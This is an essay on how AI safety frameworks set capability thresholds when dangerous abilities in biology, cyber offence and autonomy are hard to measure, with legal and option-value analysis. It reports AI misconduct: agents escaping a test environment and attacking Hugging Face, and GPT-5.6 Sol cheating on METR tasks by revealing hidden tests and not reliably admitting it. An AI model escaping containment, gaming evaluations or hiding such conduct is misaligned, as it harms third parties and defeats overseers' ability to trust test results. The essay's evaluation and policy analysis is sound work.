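# Fixed or Flexible AI Capability Thresholds When Dangerous Capabilities Cannot Yet Be Measured Reliably

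## Capability thresholds and the laws that make them binding

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and most large developers have since done the same. These frameworks were voluntary at first. In *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that developers had already made them an industry best practice, but said that not all developers reported consistently enough to protect the public. California now requires the largest developers to have a framework and follow it, and New York will do so from January 2027.

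The central part of a framework is its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. One such ability is helping someone build a biological weapon. Nobody can yet measure most of these abilities reliably, so a developer or legislator who fixes a threshold now may put it in the wrong place. If they leave it open, they may find later that it constrains no one.

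### How an if-then commitment works

Frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments. Developers promise that if a model reaches a certain capability, they will have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or training it further.

For an example, take a phrase from SB 53, which lists "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a biological weapon among the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. A developer could turn it into a commitment like this (an invented clause, not any company's text):

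> If a model can give a person without specialist training expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, then we will not release the model until our safeguards reliably block that help.

To write that sentence, the developer first has to decide how bad an outcome it is guarding against. SB 53 sets its cutoff at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The developer then has to work out which model capabilities would make such an outcome more likely. For biological weapons, that mostly means the ability to help with the steps at which an untrained person would otherwise fail.

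Developers cannot test for a dangerous capability directly by asking volunteers to build a weapon. Instead they use exam questions about virology, harmless laboratory protocols that require similar skills, and trials that compare people working with the model to people working without it. These trials measure uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing the harmful task. Any of these results is an indicator, meaning a sign that the model may have reached the threshold, but it is not the threshold itself.

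The comparison group matters because a model that repeats a textbook adds little. SB 53 similarly excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data).

Then the developer compares the indicators with the threshold. If the model is clearly below it, the release can go ahead. If the model is clearly above it, the developer first puts safeguards in place: filters on what the model will answer, monitoring of accounts, and protection of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) against theft. Often the results will be unclear, and a lot then depends on the default, the rule that applies until the evidence shows whether the model has reached the threshold. The example clause has no stated default.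 Read literally, it favours release, because it requires safeguards only once the model has been shown to reach the threshold.

### Precision and amendability are separate choices

The example clause is also not very precise. Two honest assessors could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the assistance was "expert-level", or whether the safeguards blocked it "reliably". For a precise threshold, the drafter states the test and the trigger in advance, so an outsider can check whether a model met it. A general standard is a lasting duty stated in broad terms, such as keeping risk acceptable, and someone decides case by case what it requires.

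Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of who is covered. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that it will be covered, how simple the determination is, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it. Drafters could use much the same criteria as a decent checklist for the precision of a capability threshold.

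A threshold can be worded precisely or vaguely, and either kind can be easy or hard to change. How hard depends on the amendment procedure, which sets who may change the threshold, on what evidence, with what notice and from what date. The invented clauses below, all about biological weapons, illustrate the four combinations.

| | Hard to change | Easy to change |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise threshold** | "Stronger safeguards apply if untrained people complete the listed laboratory steps at least twice as often with the model as without it." (In a statute; only the legislature can alter the figure.) | "Stronger safeguards apply if untrained people complete the listed laboratory steps at least twice as often with the model as without it. We may revise this figure on 60 days' notice, with reasons." (In a developer's framework.) |
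| **General standard** | "A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent its models from helping anyone to build a biological weapon." (In a statute.) | "We will keep the risk of biological misuse acceptably low." (In a developer's framework, which the developer may reword.) |

The computing-power figure that determines which models SB 53 covers is precise and hard to change, because the Department of Technology can only recommend a new figure and the Legislature has to enact it. A federal duty of care would also be hard to change, but it would be a general standard. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted such a duty in September.

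People tend to overlook the top right cell. A developer bound by that clause can be found in breach this month, even though the figure may change next year.

### SB 53 and the duty to follow one's own framework

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

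SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The words "comply with" create the adherence duty, a legal duty to follow the framework the developer has published. Without them, SB 53 would be a disclosure law, and a developer could legally ignore its published framework as long as it did not lie about whether it was following it.

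The codified section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists ten topics that a framework must address. They include the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, risks from the developer's internal use of its models, and how the developer will revisit and update the framework. Thresholds are the second topic. The developer must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and then how it applies safeguards based on those assessments. Under the section, the developer decides where to set each threshold and how precisely to word it.

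The state can compare the framework with other required disclosures. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

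Under SB 53, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a developer just over the law's revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest companies it is far less. The total penalty could therefore depend largely on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not specify. If a developer runs a model for ninety days without a promised safeguard, a court could count that as one violation or as ninety.

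SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, with an exception for statements the developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The law has no such exception for a developer that breaks its framework by honest mistake, although the severity of the violation affects the size of the penalty.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

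New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to implement, publish and follow frameworks from January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk. The state's Department of Financial Services will write rules under the Act and enforce it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, but published summaries differ, so the figure needs checking against the statute.

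Illinois has enacted SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models that sign its safety chapter commit to adopting and implementing a framework with risk tiers defined by capability. They can rely on the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since August 2, 2026.

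### Enforcement and federal law since October 2026

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The caption of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants injunctions, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that no court has yet ruled on the claims. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered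 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Bans on unfair business practices and public nuisances are general standards much older than any capability threshold. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Part of the reason may be that the law counts loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report, only if it causes death or bodily injury. The state could still plead the older laws because they are broader than SB 53's specific list. The court must decide whether they apply as broadly as Bonta claims.

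Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law as of December 2, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own "new substantive obligations" on how developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits, and report incidents. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting cited in the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

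Members of both parties support compulsory frameworks for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a federal statute could still displace the adherence duty, which remains in force for now.

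### The dispute

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench policies that do not work if they respond too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The same dilemma applies to a single threshold.

One clause in the table calls for stronger safeguards when a model doubles the success rate of untrained people. A model that raises that rate from 1 percent to 2 percent triggers the safeguards. A model that raises it from 40 percent to 70 percent does not, because 70 is only 1.75 times 40, even though this model adds thirty successes per hundred attempts and the first adds one. A drafter who had seen no trial results might well miss this problem. Once the clause is in a statute, the error stays until the legislature amends it, and in the meantime a developer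 can release the more dangerous model and truthfully report that it complied.

This is an argument for loose wording, or at least for wording that can be changed quickly. The American Enterprise Institute takes a related view of regulation in general. It prefers to start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

A loose threshold, however, may bind nobody. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that the bill as drafted would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Developers would not know what to do. Vague terms also make enforcement difficult. If a developer has promised to keep biological risk "acceptably low", the Attorney General must first establish what the developer meant by acceptable, and the best evidence will be the developer's own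 account. A precise threshold has a similar weakness if the developer can change it at will, since a developer that expects to cross it in March can move it in February, though SB 53 requires the developer to publish the change and a justification.

The adherence duty gives developers a stronger reason to write vague thresholds, because the state will hold them to the text they write. While frameworks were voluntary, a developer that missed an exact threshold risked some embarrassment. Now it could also be violating the law, which is much less likely if the threshold is vague. A company lawyer reviewing a draft framework has an obvious reason to replace "twice as often" with "significantly". If two developers have identical models and safeguards, the one with the more checkable framework carries the greater legal risk.

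It is hard to say how strongly this pushes developers towards vagueness. The penalties are small for companies of this size, and an evasive framework can hurt a developer's standing with customers, regulators and staff. Vague wording also carries some legal risk, since a court may interpret "acceptable" more strictly than the developer did. But the pressure is still towards vagueness, and OpenAI and Anthropic now keep separate compliance documents for these laws, which at least suggests that they consider legal exposure when deciding what to put in each document.

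SB 53 accepts the risk in order to draw on the companies' expertise. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, the companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes as it begins to carry out the law.

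Governor Gavin Newsom's expert panel recommended on November 18 that the state set baseline standards instead of the companies, with independent testing to verify them. The recommendations, reproduced in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), are a blueprint for bills, which legislators could not propose before December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the state set the biological-weapons threshold, the developer would no longer write its own obligations, but the state would still need a test to determine when a model has reached the threshold.

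## Judging how well a dangerous capability can be measured

A drafter should find out what is wrong with the available tests before choosing any wording, because different faults call for different clauses. More research can fix only some of these faults.

A test can fail in three ways. Its results can be noisy, because with ten runs or a few dozen volunteers, chance can change the score a lot. It can measure the wrong thing, as when a virology exam is used to judge practical laboratory skill. Or its results can be out of date by the time they arrive because developers have released stronger models.

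Noise is the easiest problem to fix. Researchers can repeat the test, although they need about four times as many runs to halve the uncertainty. Repetition doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Researchers then need a different test, and for some dangers, running the ideal test would be a crime. Research can't fully eliminate delays either, because it takes time. Assessors can start earlier or use faster tests, and a drafter can set the trigger lower to allow for the delay.

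These cures also get in each other's way. A bigger laboratory trial is less noisy but takes longer to finish, while an automated exam is ready in days but tells less about the laboratory. So a framework that promises "better tests" promises very little unless it also names the fault they are meant to fix. (The next section works out what a better test is worth.)

### Biology and the zone of ambiguity

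Anthropic (2026) used the phrase "zone of ambiguity" when it announced version 3.0 of its safety framework in February. Its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high.

This happened because quick exams are better at ruling out the danger than at confirming it. If a model cannot answer questions about virology, it probably cannot coach a beginner through the work, so a failed exam is decent evidence of safety. But the beginner still has to do the work by hand, which makes a passed exam only weak evidence of danger. Once models began to pass, developers needed trials with people in laboratories.

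Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report such a trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

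Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With only nine successes in total, that difference is almost no evidence about whether AI helps or hinders. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

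The clause in the previous section calls for stronger safeguards when untrained people succeed at least twice as often with the model. The interval includes both 1, which would mean that the models did not help, and 2, the trigger. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures well, the true ratio has roughly a 13 percent chance of being above 2. The release would go ahead if the clause required safeguards only once someone had shown a doubling, but not if it required them until someone had ruled a doubling out.

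A bigger trial could settle the matter, but it would have to be far larger than the one Hong and colleagues ran. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculated afterwards that their trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At a base rate of 6.6 percent, the usual sample-size formula gives roughly 250 people per group for an 80 percent chance of telling a true doubling from no effect. Showing that a true ratio of 1.4 lies below 2 would take around 1,200 people per group, some fifteen times the size of the original trial, which already filled a laboratory for a summer.

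Researchers can learn more from a small trial by counting partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. They estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. Partial progress is a less noisy measure, but it is further from the threshold, because someone who gets two steps further and then fails has not made a virus. A drafter has to decide in advance whether partial progress counts.

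The trial also shows that benchmarks can differ greatly from laboratory work. The models had done well on biology benchmarks, which consist mostly of questions that experts wrote in technical language. Novices may not know what to ask, or notice when an answer is wrong. The models gave the AI group usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

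A laboratory trial still only approximates the real danger. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than an attacker's. But they could not study at home, get help from other people or join the steps into one project, and they had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. A better trial could remove some of these limitations, but no trial with volunteers will replace the harmless virus with a dangerous one.

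The trial's results were late. The models changed while it was running: GPT-5 arrived on August 7, 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. The paper came out six months later, and by December 2026 the newest model in it was more than fifteen months old. Anthropic describes the same problem with the laboratory research it has supported, which takes so long that more powerful models are available by the time it ends.

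### Cyberattacks and what a completed run proves

Tests of cyber ability can come closer to a real attack, because a model can attack a simulated network without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before release, builds such networks, which it calls ranges. The best known is The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished it in 6 of 10 runs and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

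On December 1 AISI published results for a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately built-in way to break in. Mathur gives the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The last column below adds a 95 percent confidence interval for each model's true success rate, calculated with the exact binomial method, which suits small numbers of runs.

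| Model | Range | Completed runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The intervals for The Last Ones are very wide, and they overlap. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate of about 45 percent, their results would still differ by at least three runs in about a quarter of such comparisons. A clause that applied when a model "succeeds in at least half of attempts" would have covered the later version but not the earlier one, quite possibly by chance.

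But a completed run proves that the model can do it, however noisy the measured success rate is. The exact rate may not matter much to an attacker who can try again. If the April version's true success rate was 7 percent, the bottom of its interval, ten independent attempts would still give about an even chance of at least one success. At 30 percent, the chance would be 97 percent. This assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts and shuts the attacker out. Testing a threshold based on whether a model "can complete" an attack therefore takes few runs, while testing one based on whether it does so "reliably" takes many.

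Mythos Preview has demonstrated a narrower capability than "hack a company". The Last Ones has no active defenders and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say for sure how the model would do against well-defended networks.

A failed run is much weaker evidence of what a model can do than a successful one. The April version did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that range and never got a proper attempt at the industrial equipment. The next version completed the range. In the tests The Decoder describes, AISI could not tell whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Results also depend on how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) each run is allowed.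 AISI allowed up to 100 million per run on The Last Ones, and performance was still improving at that limit.

A pass-or-fail result also gives little warning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every completed run about two months later. Counting completed steps would give people who draft thresholds more notice. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps before Mythos Preview averaged 22 and completed all 32 in some runs.

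Zero Energy removed most of the noise, but doubts remain about what it measured. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limitations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and one important Windows defence was off. Unlike most real networks, it had no cloud services. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who said that nobody should read the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.

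These details matter because thresholds use the same words. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI still used that definition in September 2026, when it assessed GPT-6 Astra with automated benchmarks and expert judgement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in the company's own tests that month the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The same model beat AISI's hardened range eleven times. Both findings can be correct, since the targets were different. If a drafter writes "hardened" without listing the defences, the assessor's choice of target can determine whether a model meets the threshold.

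Even good tests go out of date fast. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next models beat that trend. At that pace, the length doubles in about the time it takes to build a test like Zero Energy. Results can also come too late to inform a release decision. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, OpenAI launched it in the middle of the month, and the results came out on December 1, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI may have seen them earlier, but the public could not have used them to object to the release.

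Older tests can no longer distinguish between strong models. AISI has a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, of which only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate how long a task the models can handle. The limit keeps the results comparable over time, but it also makes them understate what the models can do. The results are therefore useful for following a trend, but they would be a poor trigger for a threshold meant to capture a model's full ability.

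### Autonomy and automated research

Measurement is weakest for the danger that models will work unsupervised for long periods and eventually do AI research themselves. The usual indicator is the 50 percent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains it as the time a human would need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours, however long the model takes.

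METR, the research nonprofit that developed the measure, tried to apply it to GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same software. In some tasks it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted the hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the horizon in three ways:

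- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40.
- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

If a framework called for stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, the model would be below the threshold under METR's standard rule and above it under either of the other two. The middle interval is extremely wide partly because of noise, since discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Longer tasks and more runs would narrow the interval, but they would not show whether a model that cheated on a task could have solved it without cheating. METR's standard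 rule treats the model as if it could not, and so may understate its ability.

This probably affects more than one model. When AISI began checking for cheating, every model it checked attempted it, and models did not reliably admit it when asked. A drafter can at least set the scoring rule before the test, so that nobody chooses it after seeing which answer is convenient. Models may also behave differently when tested, so OpenAI allows its assessors to replace the measured result with a cautious upper estimate in that case.

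METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but an outsider could not have derived it from METR's test. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement and noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not lead it to change its conclusions.

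For automated research, it is also difficult to determine how much of the progress is due to the model. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' position in 2024. One way a model can reach the "Critical" threshold is by causing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running.

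Applying either test requires knowing how fast the work would have gone without the AI. Suppose a developer needed twenty weeks for a generation of models in 2024 and now needs four, but over the same period it has also bought much more computing power, doubled its staff and learned from its rivals' published work. Measuring speed alone cannot show how much of the fivefold speed-up came from the AI and how much from these other changes. The laboratory trial with novices had a comparison group, but there is no matching company that went without the AI, and staff who joined after 2024 have no earlier baseline.

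The company could create a comparison by randomly assigning some researchers to work without AI for a few months. This would be expensive, and it would test today's researchers, who have built their habits around the tools, rather than those of 2024. The Critical test, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, is also late by design, because it detects a speed-up only after the developer has had several months of accelerated research. OpenAI also offers a leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which would come sooner but is much vaguer.

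### OpenAI's rule that a tracked risk must be measurable

One response is to set thresholds only for capabilities that someone can measure. OpenAI has a rule like this. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, a risk becomes a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and required safeguards, only if it meets five criteria. One is that the risk is measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". The other four are that there is a plausible route to severe harm, and that the harm is severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

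Three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Risks that might cause severe harm but fail a criterion can become "Research Categories". The five Research Categories include a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, and its ability to assist with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to study how the harm could happen, work on better tests, and publish summaries where feasible, but it does not set High and Critical thresholds for these categories. Some can still lead to further requirements. For example, if a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked area and can also act for long periods without direction, OpenAI requires an extra report on safeguards against the model itself.

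There is a good case for the rule. A threshold that nobody can test would give false comfort and leave the decision to whoever argued most confidently. The rule also encourages people to build the missing tests.

A capability can be dangerous even when it is hard to measure. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to the research list partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This limit is not evidence that a model would be harmless in the hands of someone with stolen material, and because it comes from secrecy laws, OpenAI cannot remove it through its own research. The problem is worse under a law like SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A developer can hardly breach a threshold it never set, so the risks that are hardest to measure could end up with the weakest obligations.

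OpenAI does not apply the criterion very strictly anyway. It tracks self-improvement despite the attribution problem. And even in the tracked areas the tests do not decide the matter alone. Automated tests have preset levels that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, after which an internal group of leaders weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. "Measurable" therefore means something like "we have useful indicators", which is a much easier condition to meet than "an outsider could check the answer". (Measurability does not explain every omission. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.)

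Measurability is better used to decide what form an obligation takes than whether there is one. A risk with a sound test can have a precise trigger, but other risks still need a default and some kind of duty. For those risks, the developer should have to say what evidence would allow it to write a more precise trigger.

### Questions to put to any test

A drafter can ask the following questions about any test proposed as the basis for a threshold. The drafter should keep the answers on file with the draft, because whoever amends the clause later will need them.

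1. Which parts of the harmful task does the test leave out, and would including them make the task harder or easier?
2. What is the 95 percent interval, and does it contain the trigger? If it does, what does the clause require in the meantime?
3. How many more runs or participants would move the interval clear of the trigger, how long would that take, and how many new models will developers probably release before then?
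4. If the model fails, how much does that show? Would a larger budget, better tools or a more skilled user have changed the result?
5. How close are current models to the maximum score? A test that they nearly all pass can no longer show that a model is safe.
6. Who decided what counts as success, and when? Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure after their trial had ended, though before they knew who was in which group. That was a reasonable correction, and they disclosed it. A developer with a release date might make the same kind of change for worse reasons.
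7. Which version of the model did the assessors test, and is it the version that the developer will release?
8. What is the comparison? If nobody did the same work without the model, what supports the claim that the model made the difference?
9. Who can publish the result if the developer dislikes it?

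## Working out what flexibility is worth

People who want to leave a threshold open usually argue that better evidence is on its way. Real-options theory, a branch of economics, offers a way to check that argument by calculating the option value, which is the expected gain from being able to decide after more evidence arrives instead of now. This value can be large, but it can also be zero, even when everyone is very uncertain.

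### Forests, a ring road and a factory

The idea came from work on environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied activities with uncertain environmental costs. They found that in certain important cases the uncertainty itself lowers the net benefit of going ahead, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who compare options by replacing every uncertain quantity with its average choose the irreversible one too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

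Relying on the averages is a mistake because they leave out what the city will learn. If the city keeps the forest this year, it can still build the road next year, when it knows more about what the forest is worth. It would learn this too late to save the forest if it built the road now.

Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a factory costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year, starting immediately. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there permanently. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $600 on average, so a simple calculation favours building. But a firm that waits a year can build only if the price has risen, which is worth about $773 on average. The option to wait is therefore worth about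 $173, even after the firm gives up the first year's sale.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for this kind of gain: the outcome must be uncertain, the decision must be hard to reverse, and the delay must bring new information. According to the chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

Even when all three conditions hold, waiting isn't always right. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree and that a delay can mean missing the moment to act. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the usual case for waiting can also fail when people are very unwilling to trade well-being in one period for well-being in another.

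### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a new AI model with a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and is released without safeguards, it will cause 100 units of harm. Safeguards cost 20 units and prevent all of that harm. (A unit could be a million or a billion dollars, since only the ratios matter.) Before release, the developer can run a test that gives the right answer with probability q, whether or not the model is dangerous. For now, assume that whoever decides cares about all the harm.

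A framework could set a fixed rule today. Always using safeguards would mean a loss of 20, while never using them would mean an expected loss of 0.5 × 100, or 50. The better fixed rule is therefore to always use them.

Or the framework could leave the decision until the test result is in. The test gives a warning half the time, so safeguards cost 10 on average. With probability 0.5 × (1 − q), the model is dangerous and the test misses it, which adds 50 × (1 − q) in expected harm. At q = 0.9, the total is 10 + 5 = 15. That is 5 less than the fixed rule of always using safeguards, so the option is worth 5. For any q:

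> Option value = 20 − 10 − 50 × (1 − q) = 0.5 × (20 − 100 × (1 − q))

The last form is easier to interpret. The test gives an all-clear half the time. The developer then saves the 20 that safeguards would have cost, but runs a 1 − q chance of causing harm of 100. At q = 0.8 the saving equals the expected harm, so the option is worth nothing. Below 0.8 the formula turns negative, but a sensible developer would ignore the test and keep the safeguards on, so the option value stays at zero.

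| Test accuracy (q) | Expected cost if the developer follows the test | Expected cost of the best policy | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | 35 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Every row starts with the same 50 percent chance of danger, yet the option value ranges from 0 to 10, because it depends on whether a test is accurate enough to change the decision and not on uncertainty alone. Raising a test's accuracy from 50 to 75 percent would be real progress, but the developer should still use safeguards whatever the result.

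A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. If a test misses a share m of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for a share a of harmless ones, the option value is 10 − 40m − 10a, or zero if that is negative. A percentage point of misses therefore reduces the value four times as much as a percentage point of false alarms. The laboratory trial with novices had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a doubling is the danger, m is about 0.64, and the trial would have no option value in this example even if it never raised a false alarm.

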